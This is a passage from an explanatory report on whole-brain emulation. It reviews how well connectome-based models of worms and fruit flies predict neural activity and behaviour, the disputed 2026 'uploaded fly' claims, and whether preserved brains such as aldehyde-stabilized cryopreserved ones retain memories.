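Recording and stimulating neurons at the same time is difficult in a worm that is free to move. Shipley, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneous optogenetic manipulation and calcium imaging in freely moving C. elegans*, built a microscope that followed a crawling worm, located chosen neurons in each image and recorded or stimulated them, but it did not cover the whole brain. *TWISP*, which describes a strain of worm engineered for whole-brain experiments, notes that the usual combinations of glowing and light-sensitive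 proteins work poorly for this. The light used to read the glowing protein can activate the light-sensitive one, and the added proteins can harm the animal. Large recordings from freely moving animals remain scarce in every species, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues immobilised 113 awake worms and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second in 1,310 of those pairs, or 6 per cent.

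The results matched the wiring poorly. Many pairs of neurons joined directly by a synapse showed no effect. Because signals can also take indirect routes, Randi and colleagues built a model that allowed for every route. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity, and its timing from standard assumptions. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to respond more. But across all pairs, the model's predictions fit the data worse than predicting the average response for every pair would have.

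The researchers then let software choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the wiring diagram, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor. This suggests that some signals do not travel through the mapped connections, so better estimates of synaptic strength would probably not be enough.

Neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that drift through the fluid between cells, explain part of the gap. In 18 mutant worms that could not release them normally, signals followed the wiring somewhat more closely. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it had a strong effect on three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent. In the mutants these responses shrank or vanished. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, and their signals travelled about as fast as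 those between other pairs. This kind of signalling therefore occurs beyond the mammalian oxytocin neurons described in the previous section.

The comparison has limits. Wrong assumptions in the model may explain part of the mismatch, and the engineered worms were sluggish, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second when free to move, against 0.15 for normal worms. Drifting peptides may also matter less in a larger brain, where they have further to travel. Still, the measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in an unstimulated worm better than any model based on the wiring did.

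#### BAAIWorm

Most worm modellers fill the gaps in the wiring diagram by fitting their models to data. *OpenWorm* describes an open project that combines a simulated body, which moves through fluid or gel, with software for modelling the nervous system. The most ambitious result so far is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team in Beijing published in December 2024 (National Biomedical Imaging Center, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*).

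BAAIWorm's neurons are much more detailed than point neurons. Each has a realistic shape, several electrical compartments, and ion channels based on recordings from single cells. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* describes how the team first connected these neurons according to the connectome. This gave the model the right structure but not realistic activity, so the team then adjusted the strength and sign of the connections. With a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment, the finished model zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does.

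The model covers 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement, less than half of the nervous system, so it is not a whole-brain emulation by the 90 or 95 per cent standard described earlier. A more serious problem is that the fitting may compensate for a missing chemical signal by giving a synapse the wrong sign or strength. The model could then zigzag correctly despite the error.

A better check is to stimulate the model's neurons one at a time and compare the result with measurements from real worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares a simulated map of this kind with Randi's measured one, but only for a small group of neurons that control crawling, which is a much easier test than the whole worm would be. Without stimulation, the model's forward-movement neurons settle at higher activity than its reversal neurons, a bias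 that other researchers had also found in the worm's network.

### A model of the fly brain with one adjustable number

A fruit fly's brain has several hundred times as many neurons as a worm, but simple models of it have done surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the commonest kind of point neuron. Each neuron *i* has a voltage *v<sub>i</sub>* and a total synaptic input *g<sub>i</sub>*, which change according to two equations:

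d*v<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = (*g<sub>i</sub>* − (*v<sub>i</sub>* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*

d*g<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = −*g<sub>i</sub>* / *τ*

The first equation makes the neuron "leaky": without input, its voltage drifts back to the resting value *V*<sub>rest</sub> at a rate set by *T*. The second makes each input fade over a time *τ*. When another neuron *j* fires, the model waits for a short delay and then adds a weight *w<sub>ji</sub>* to *g<sub>i</sub>*:

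*w<sub>ji</sub>* = (number of synapses from *j* to *i*) × (+1 or −1) × *W*

If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, returns to its resting voltage, and cannot respond again for a moment.

| Quantity | Value for every neuron |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, and voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Leak time *T* | 20 ms |
| Fading time of an input *τ* | 5 ms |
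| Delay from a spike to its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| Weight of one synapse *W* | 0.275 mV |

With these values, a resting neuron fires if it receives spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or through about 50 that each carry 100 spikes a second.

All the values except *W* came from earlier models of the fly or from electrical recordings. Shiu and colleagues chose *W* so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats through. The model treats a neuron's connections as inhibitory if its neurotransmitter is GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. Software predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the electron-microscope images.

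The model also gives every neuron the same electrical properties and leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, moods and learning. No neuron fires until the experimenter stimulates something. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, so they used it only to predict which neurons would respond and whether a change would raise or lower the response.

#### Feeding and grooming

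They had tuned *W* on MN9's response to sugar, so the model did not predict that response, but it did predict which other neurons take part. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could drive MN9.

A larger test used flies in which light could switch on one type of neuron at a time. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types would drive MN9, and 10 of those made the flies lift the proboscis. So did four of the 95 types predicted to have no effect. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87 per cent. Its more impressive result was identifying 10 of the 14 types that had an effect, with only one false positive.

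Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Without the test of 106 types, 84 per cent agreed. Making *W* 30 per cent larger or smaller reduced the overall accuracy only to 88 or 85 per cent, so the results did not depend on precise tuning.

Two predictions are especially good evidence because nobody knew the answers in advance. The model predicted that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought might attract flies to mild salt, would suppress feeding, but not enough to overcome very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both parts. The other prediction involved two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the grooming neuron, although one would expect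 both to do so from the synapse counts alone. Recordings from flies confirmed this. The difference apparently arises because the second group also excites neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron.

The model's failures have recognisable causes. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by silencing another inhibitory neuron. That other neuron is already silent in the model, so Phantom has no effect. The model also failed to predict that a neuron called Usnea is important for feeding. When experimenters blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off, which suggests that it works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The results also depend on how the model treats glutamate, which can excite as well as inhibit neurons. When the modellers treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed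 feeding in the model.

These successes also involve only a small part of the brain. Even strong sugar stimulation activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. Feeding and grooming rely on short pathways from a sense to a movement, and biologists had studied them for years.

### Wiring plus a task, or wiring plus recordings

The fly's visual system shows more clearly what wiring alone can predict. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled 64 types of neuron that help the fly see motion, 45,669 neurons in all. Most early visual neurons do not spike, so the model uses smoothly varying voltages. The connectome supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and measurements of gene activity supplied their signs (excitatory or inhibitory).

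The connectome left 734 values unknown: a resting voltage and a response time for each type of neuron, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million. Lappalainen and colleagues set these values by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. They trained 50 networks from different starting points and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of real neurons.

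Together, the networks correctly predicted whether a neuron prefers light or dark for all 32 types whose preference was known from experiments. They also predicted that neurons called T4 and T5 respond to movement in particular directions, as they do in flies. A model with the full wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted light and dark preferences well but did badly on direction, so in this system wiring alone was not enough to predict the more complex property. A trained model with only a rough summary of which types connect to which did badly overall.

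Researchers can train a model on a circuit's task only if they know what that task is. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge will be to do the same for a whole brain, since nobody knows exactly what most of its circuits do. Some researchers try to infer a circuit's purpose directly from its wiring. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used this approach to predict that six types of fly neuron help detect shapes, and left the prediction for others to test.

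Modellers can use recordings of neural activity in place of knowledge of the task. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how many recordings are necessary. They created artificial "teacher" networks and trained "student" networks that had the same wiring but were not given the properties of the individual neurons. Students trained only to match the teacher's performance often did so with quite different internal activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises this line of work as showing that one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to identify the right one.

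This is the most hopeful result for emulating large brains. But the teacher and student networks follow the same kind of equations, so only the student's parameter values have to be found. A model of a real brain may also use the wrong equations. If two neurons communicate through peptides and the model includes only synapses, recording a few more neurons would reveal an error but would not supply the missing mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that recordings of undisturbed activity often fail to determine a model's parameter values, and they want experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons.

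### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fly. The fly walked around a sandpit, cleaned itself and ate slices of banana, while a display alongside showed a fly's brain. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

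The company's own explanation, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. The team, which included Philip Shiu, connected his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
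2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. Software reads a few chosen output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands.
4. The body carries out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, but Eon used a handful. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, controlled turning, another controlled forward speed, and others triggered grooming. The motor neuron MN9 represented feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body, and Eon Systems concedes that such choices can be somewhat arbitrary. Controllers separate from the brain model, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The company compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict the car's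 path without simulating the engine.

The team fed the output of Lappalainen's visual model into the brain model, but the account calls this activity "somewhat decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did. The simulated fly could not learn, and it had no hunger, hormones or other changing internal state. Eon Systems also says the results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

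Critics objected mainly that the public claim did not match this account. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body which already knows how to walk and groom can hide a bad brain model. A random signal, or a model of another animal's brain, might also produce fly-like behavior. The virtual world may have been so simple that only one action made sense at each moment. The foundation adds that the brain activity shown in the video came from Lappalainen's visual model, while Shiu's model sent commands to the body. Viewers could easily have assumed that the activity they saw was making the fly move.

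Andregg replied that uploading has levels. But if any model that uses a connectome counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was already one in 2024, before it had a body. It also doesn't meet all five conditions for a minimal emulation in the survey by Zanichelli, Shiu and colleagues, because it gives every neuron the same properties and so hardly represents the diversity of cell types.

The Carboncopies Foundation wants an emulation to match a real fly's internal activity as well as its movements. It asks whether the digital fly has a working internal compass, whether its state changes as a real fly's does, and whether it has the memories of one particular fly. Those are fair tests for an upload. Eon's account does not report a much easier test that would have answered the criticism that the body produced all the behavior. That test would scramble the brain's wiring, keep the body and the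 commands the same, and check whether the fly still finds its food.

Eon's demonstration did contain something new. In Shiu's original experiments, researchers stimulated some neurons in the model and read the responses of others, and the model's output had no effect on its next input. In Eon's version it did, and nobody had trained the brain model to control the body. This was useful engineering, and there would have been little to dispute if the company had described it that way.

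### The game-playing flies of September 2026

Eon's model had no nerve cord, where a real fly works out how to move its legs. The male fly's connectome, released in its final form on 3 September 2026, includes one. Within two days Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, had connected a model of the connectome to the game *Minecraft*, according to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). Others soon showed simulated fly brains that seemed to play *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Webb reported in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) that there were hundreds of such projects by the end of the month.

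The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the projects' code where it was available, and concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the projects do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it had learned one song too closely and could not play others, so it hardly used what it saw. Other projects added a flexible trainable program on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome's own connection strengths. A trainable network can learn to play a simple game from almost any wiring, so we learn little about the fly from its success.

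A few builders were more careful. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a model of 166,700 neurons that uses Shiu's values, takes input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. The machine's motion sensors feed back into the neurons a fly uses to sense its balance and leg position. The *Doom* and *Super Mario 64* versions have no such feedback from a body, according to the same account. But the builder still decided how activity in the leg neurons would be converted into motor speed. Mineault welcomes the public interest but says that getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

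### An untrained nervous system in a body

A month later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the controlled test that Eon's demonstration lacked (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). They built a model of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept all of Shiu's values, including *W*, and did not train the model. For comparison, they made a rewired version in which every neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but connected to different neurons.

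Before adding a body, they tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known. They wrote down what would count as success before each test, and a pathway passed only if it worked in the real wiring and failed in the rewired version.

| Result | Number | Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 7 | Sugar triggers feeding; bitter suppresses it; two tests of visual neurons that trigger escape; two types of steering neuron; one type of grooming neuron |
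| Passed only in part, or after a change to the model | 4 | The last link of the escape pathway; a third type of steering neuron; neurons for forward and for backward walking |
| Failed | 4 | Sugar on the legs; three tests of visual neurons |

The results suggested that a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of the target neuron's input. The last link of the escape pathway supplies only 0.5 per cent of its target's input through ordinary synapses. In a real fly, gap junctions carry most of the signal across that link, and the model's pathway worked once the team added an equivalent connection by hand. Some other neurons had an effect only after the team gave every neuron a little random background activity.

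The sugar result is weaker than it looks. Shiu had tuned *W* so that MN9 would fire strongly when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second. In the new map, with the same *W*, MN9 stayed silent at that rate and fired only about twice a second when the input doubled. The value tuned on one map did not carry over well to the next, either because the two flies differ or because the two maps count synapses differently.

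Minnick and colleagues ran 20 simulated flies with bodies through nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. Flies with the real wiring reached 95 per cent of the sources, and those with rewired brains reached 18 per cent. A fly wandering at random would have reached about 7 per cent. When the team switched off the senses and replayed the leg commands from successful flies, the flies reached only 2 per cent, so the successful flies had been responding to what they sensed and not just following a lucky path.

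This answers the objection that any signal would do, because only the wiring changed while the body and the rules stayed the same. But the rules also shaped the behaviour. One fixed rule turned the activity of the leg neurons into steps, and it adjusted each turn using neurons whose role in approaching and avoiding odours was already known. The rule also wrongly made the simulated fly turn away from the side with more activity, whereas stimulating the same steering neuron makes a real fly turn towards the stimulated side. Both types of steering neuron were counted as passing because they activated the legs on the correct side, not because they turned the fly the right way.

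#### Smell and learning

The model also responded wrongly to smells at first. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent smells in the mushroom body. In the model it activated 68 per cent, and different odours activated nearly the same cells. The activity also continued after the odour had gone. The main cause was a group of excitatory neurons early in the smell pathway, whose signals went round in a loop. Minnick and colleagues had to cut the effect of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value to bring the response into a realistic range. The software that predicts neurotransmitters had also mislabelled a large inhibitory neuron, which should keep the response sparse, as excitatory.

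The connectome shows where learning happens but not the rule for it, so the team also added a simple one in which simulated dopamine weakened the synapses leading out of the Kenyon cells. After training, simulated flies that had approached an odour turned away from it. The learning applied mainly to the trained odour only after the correction to the smell pathway.

### How far does wiring alone go?

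Models built from wiring alone have predicted which neurons take part in several short pathways from the fly's senses to its muscles, and sometimes whether those neurons excite or suppress the response. They have also predicted which visual neurons prefer light or dark. With fixed rules for the body added, such a model can guide a simulated fly to an odour. In some circuits, the details of the neurons seem to matter little if the wiring is right. Minnick and colleagues cite a model of the fly's internal compass that works over a wide range of parameter settings.

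Even these models need more than wiring. They also need a sign for every connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits, which modellers infer from images or gene activity, and at least one tuned parameter. Mistakes in the signs can be serious, as the results for glutamate and the smell pathway show. Models based on wiring have not predicted realistic firing rates, how a fly detects the direction of motion, what happens when neurons are already active before a stimulus arrives, or the effects of neuropeptides. No fly model has been shown to behave normally for hours, change its behaviour with hunger, or reproduce the habits of the particular fly whose brain was mapped.

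Researchers have tested models of the worm and the fly in very different ways, so the fly models' better results don't show that the fly is easier to model. Randi's team examined how every neuron in the worm's head affects nearly every other, and the wiring predicted those effects poorly. The fly modellers mostly tested pathways that biologists already understood. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* offers one reason why the fly might be easier. In its simplified model, activity in the fly's brain stays mostly within small, separate groups of neurons, so an error in one group would not spread far. The paper also notes that only experiments that disturb the neurons can show how far signals travel. Nobody has yet made a map like Randi's for a whole fly brain, so a fly model that passes most of its tests could still be wrong about most of the brain.

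## Does a preserved brain hold a person's memories and ability to learn?

Shiu's fly model uses the wiring of one particular fly, but nobody has checked whether the model contains anything that fly had learned. An emulation of a particular person would have to contain much of what that person had learned. Its builders could recover this only if memories are stored in the physical structure of the brain, survive death and preservation, and show up in a scan. The ability to keep learning is a separate problem, because a preserved brain can hold what the person learned without showing how the brain learns.

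### What happens to memory when brain activity stops?

If the brain kept long-term memories as continuous electrical activity, stopping the activity would erase them. Heart surgeons come close to testing this. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they cool a patient to about 20°C or below and stop the blood flow while they repair the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. Percy, Widman and colleagues (2009), in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, sent questionnaires to 45 such patients with mentally demanding jobs. The 29 who replied had gone without circulation for 17 to 54 minutes. On a scale where 3 means "not much change", they rated themselves 3.01 on average, and their spouses or other informants rated them 3.00. Patients who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest scored almost the same.

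People are poor judges of their own memory, so tests are better evidence. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarises a study that tested patients before and after surgery. Some mental abilities, including types of memory, declined in 11 of the 29 patients whose circulation was stopped and in 13 of the 33 whose circulation was not. The surgery itself therefore seems to cause some harm, and stopping the circulation seems to add little.

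These operations do not always stop the brain's electrical activity completely. According to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*, 75 to 88 per cent of patients still show electrical activity at 20°C, and stopping it in more than 95 per cent of patients requires cooling to 12.7°C. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2025) found slow brain waves during the arrest in three of the nine patients with usable recordings. The case would be stronger if researchers tested memory in patients whose recordings showed no electrical activity. Still, a few slow waves seem unlikely to maintain a lifetime of separate memories.

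Experiments with drugs also suggest that established memories are stable. A drug that stops cells from making proteins disrupts a new memory if an animal receives it during training or shortly afterwards. Given six or more days later, it has no effect on recall, according to Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*

Freezing stops chemical activity as well as electrical activity. *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015) describes worms that learned a smell as young larvae and were vitrified (cooled into a glass-like solid without ice crystals) at the next larval stage. The revived worms still showed the learned response as adults, as did worms that had been slowly frozen. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by one of the experimenters, notes that nobody has independently replicated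 the experiment and that we can learn little about mammals from such a simple nervous system. IFLScience's *Can cryopreserved brains be brought back?* reports that researchers have recovered some electrical activity from a vitrified and rewarmed mouse brain, but this falls far short of testing a memory.

Together, the evidence makes it very likely that long-term memory is stored in the brain's structure, which includes its molecules as well as its wiring. Short-term memory probably is not. In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) think it more likely to depend on temporary cell states, which current methods cannot preserve. An emulation might therefore keep the person's childhood memories but lose the memory of their last conversation.

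### Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation

Around 2014 there were two ways to preserve a whole brain, each with a serious flaw. Neuroscientists could chemically fix a brain, preserving its structure in great detail, but had no proven way to keep it for a century. Cryonicists, who store dead people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, could keep a brain indefinitely. But their antifreeze chemicals, called cryoprotectants, drew so much water out of the tissue that nobody could tell whether the connections between neurons were intact.

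Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, published in 2015, combines the two methods:

1. The experimenter anaesthetises an animal, connects its arteries to a pump and washes out the blood.
2. The pump delivers glutaraldehyde, which kills the cells and fixes the brain within minutes.
3. A detergent loosens the blood-brain barrier, the tight lining of the brain's blood vessels, so that the cryoprotectant can enter the tissue without shrinking it.
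4. The pump slowly raises the concentration of the cryoprotectant, ethylene glycol, to about 65 per cent.
5. Technicians cool the brain to −135°C, and it turns to glass.

The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 and offered a prize for a method that kept a whole mammal brain traceable and stable for at least a hundred years. A brain is traceable if someone can follow each neuron to its synapses in images of the brain. According to *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*, Hayworth watched the perfusion of a living rabbit and saw its brain come out of cold storage solid the next day. He also watched technicians rewarm and cut up a pig's brain, then imaged samples of both brains himself.

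In the pig, Hayworth found no visible ice damage, and the synapses looked as good as those in ordinary connectomics samples. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* lists abnormal clumps of lipid as the main flaw, but they did not seem to interfere with tracing. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung judged that the method met the standard, and the Foundation awarded the large-mammal prize in 2018.

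This is good evidence of quality, but it comes from very small samples. The published pig scans together cover less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and none is more than 46 micrometres across. Hayworth chose the main sites roughly at random, so he would probably have noticed widespread damage but could have missed a small damaged region. Nobody has followed an axon from one side of a preserved pig brain to the other. The prize tested only wiring, and nobody has yet read a memory out of a preserved brain.

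### Why human brains are harder to preserve

The 2015 procedure starts while the animal is alive. For a person, the law generally requires technicians to wait until a doctor has declared death. By then the blood has stopped flowing, and blockages soon form in the small vessels that should carry the fixative.

*Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, a 2026 account by the founder of Nectome, which sells brain preservation, describes nine years spent adapting the method to these conditions. The adapted method relies on physician-assisted death so that the team can give a blood thinner beforehand and have its equipment ready. Nectome's pig experiments, whose abstract appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, suggest that the team must start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, and the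 founder works to a 12-minute limit. In one pig, the surgery took four and a half minutes and the brain appears traceable.

Nectome also demonstrated the method on a rat for Andrew Critch, whose fund was considering supporting the company. The team started five minutes after the rat's heart stopped. It kept half of the preserved brain at −32°C and heated the other half to 60°C for twelve hours to imitate at least a week at room temperature. Critch picked slices at random, had a university laboratory image them and consulted several neuroscientists. He judged both halves traceable. Nectome proposes storing human brains near −32°C, which would be much easier than storing them at −135°C. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) gives the company's estimate that key molecules would degrade by 0.1 per cent in about 6,000 years at −35°C, but the estimate comes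 from chemical theory, not a storage test.

Results in people have been much worse. The human brain that Nectome's founder has preserved best came from a 46-year-old man with motor neurone disease, whose body the team perfused about 90 minutes after death. Some regions received no fixative at all, and Hayworth did not think even the well-perfused tissue was traceable.

Longer delays are common. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in Germany who asked for her brain to be preserved after her assisted suicide. The hospital had no procedure for preserving it immediately, so pathologists removed the brain 20 hours after death and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. They could still see synapses under the electron microscope, but the tissue around them was full of holes.

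A brain can also look well preserved when it is not. *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion* (Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues, 2026) describes three human brains treated with a fixative that also drew out water. The brains looked adequate or better to the eye and on medical scans, but electron microscopy showed shrunken cells and distorted membranes. Finding out whether a brain is worth scanning for emulation therefore requires taking samples from it.

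Cryoprotectant can soak into an already fixed brain from the outside. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) tracked this process with CT scans in three human brains and found that it took about nine months, as reported in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*. Their first test on dog tissue allowed too little time, and ice damaged the white matter, but a slower version kept the tissue's fine structure intact. The method makes long storage more practical, but it cannot repair damage from before fixation, and the three human brains were fixed 46 to 117 hours after death.

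McKenzie and colleagues argue that brain tissue that looks ruined may still contain enough information for future software to work out its original structure. Fibres beside a hole may be squashed but unbroken, and molecules from a structure that has disappeared may remain near its original position. The idea is untested, but researchers could test it now by letting samples decay for known periods and checking how well software reconstructs them. To copy a particular person, the software would have to recover the connections that person actually had, not just likely ones. No published work has shown a whole human brain preserved with its wiring traceable throughout.

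### What fixation loses

Even perfect fixation changes the brain. The table draws mainly on McKenzie and colleagues' review and assumes that fixation began promptly.

| Feature of the living brain | After glutaraldehyde fixation | What could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring and synapse size | Kept | Electron microscopy, or expansion microscopy if it works on the tissue |
| Which proteins are present, and where | Mostly kept | A label for each protein |
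| The exact shape of each protein | May change | Probably nothing, where the shape has changed |
| DNA and RNA | Mostly kept, but bound in place | Ordinary sequencing does not work |
| Ions and electrical charge across membranes | Lost or altered | Nothing |

A blood sample taken before death would supply the person's inherited DNA, but it would not show which genes were active in each neuron or the chemical marks on the neuron's DNA that help control that activity.

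After fixation, removing the water from a brain for electron microscopy washes out more molecules than fixation itself does. Fixed brains stored in liquid also become harder to label over the years, because antibodies bind less well to some of their proteins. How well the molecular labels described earlier work therefore depends on how a brain was stored as well as how it was fixed.

### Are memories in the wiring or in molecules?

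How much these losses matter depends on what memories consist of. In Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey of 312 neuroscientists, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. The main alternative view is that much of a memory is stored in molecules inside the cells, such as chemical marks on proteins or DNA, or ion channels that make a whole neuron fire more easily.

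McKenzie and colleagues argue from the speed of recall that memory depends on the brain's wiring, or connectome. A person can recall a memory in less than a second, using brain regions centimetres apart, and only electrical signals travelling through the connectome seem fast enough. This shows that recall uses the connections, but not that they store everything, because a change in a neuron's ion channels would also alter the signals that pass through it. McKenzie and colleagues accept this and want preservation to keep the connectome together with its molecules.

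Since 2012, researchers have tagged neurons that were active in one part of the hippocampus while an animal learned something, then used light to reactivate them and make the animal recall the memory. Others have erased memories or created artificial ones. These results tie a memory to a particular group of neurons, but they don't show whether the lasting change is in the neurons' synapses or elsewhere in the cells, because reactivating the neurons could trigger the memory in either case.

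Dendritic spines, where most excitatory synapses sit, disappear from mature hippocampal neurons in the cold and reappear in the same places when the cells are warmed. This complicates the view that synapses alone store memories, because something else must record where the spines belong, perhaps molecules left behind in the dendrite or the axon. If technicians chill a brain before fixing it, as often happens after death, a scan might also miss synapses that the person had in life.

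Experiments on worms support both sides. *Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses* (2023) reports that worms trained to ignore an attractive smell did so for up to 24 hours, and links the memory to changes in their synapses. But *Extracellular vesicles aid in the transfer of long-term associative memory* (2025) found that washing trained worms removed a long-term memory of another smell, apparently because the memory depended on something the worms had released. It also reports that tiny packets of molecules can help pass such a memory from one worm to another. They might carry a simple signal to avoid a smell, but it is much harder to imagine them carrying the details of a wedding, so the result is weak evidence about the memories people most want to keep.

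The two views overlap, since the strength of a synapse depends on molecules. If wiring and synaptic strengths are enough for an emulation, a good structural image might capture most of a person's memories. Otherwise, preservation may still have kept the necessary molecules, but the scan would need labels for many more of them, and nobody knows which ones.

#### Does a large synapse mean a strong one?

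Synapse size is the best indicator of synapse strength in a structural image. Holler and colleagues found that larger synapses in mouse cortex are stronger, presumably because they have room for more receptors and neurotransmitter.

A synapse's size indicates only its relative strength, so a modeller still has to convert it into an electrical effect. This conversion can be fragile, and in the fly models a factor tuned on one fly's map worked badly on another's. A neuron can also strengthen a synapse without changing its size, by changing the type of its receptors. The relation between size and strength may differ between types of synapse, so experimenters would have to measure it for each type, preferably in human tissue. Size will probably give a useful first estimate of strength for common excitatory synapses, but it is a much poorer guide to inhibition, neuromodulators or how easily the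 whole neuron fires.

### Why one scan cannot reveal how a brain learns

Shiu's fly model, BAAIWorm and most other brain models keep their synapses fixed while they run. A human emulation built this way might recognise old friends and hold a short conversation, but it could not learn. For that, it would need rules for plasticity, which works on several timescales:

| Type of plasticity | Typical timescale | What changes |
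|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | How much neurotransmitter a synapse releases after recent spikes |
| Long-term | Minutes to hours | The lasting strength of a synapse, through its receptors and then its size |
| Structural | Days to weeks | Which synapses exist |

Short-term plasticity is the easiest to model, because an experimenter can stimulate a synapse and watch the whole effect within seconds. Modellers have equations for long-term plasticity that fit particular patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, but it is unknown whether these equations hold for the irregular activity of a living brain. Structural plasticity is the least understood of the three.

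A learning rule describes how one state leads to the next:

new strength = *F*(old strength, recent activity, chemical state of the cell)

A destructive scan records each synapse once. A synapse's strength of 5 may have risen from 3 or fallen from 8, and the scan doesn't record the earlier strength or the activity that changed it.

The scan offers a few hints about the rules by which activity changes synapses. When an axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, both have received the same spikes, so any difference in their sizes limits how precisely activity can determine their strength. But many rules would fit these hints, which reveal almost nothing about how a synapse will respond to new experiences.

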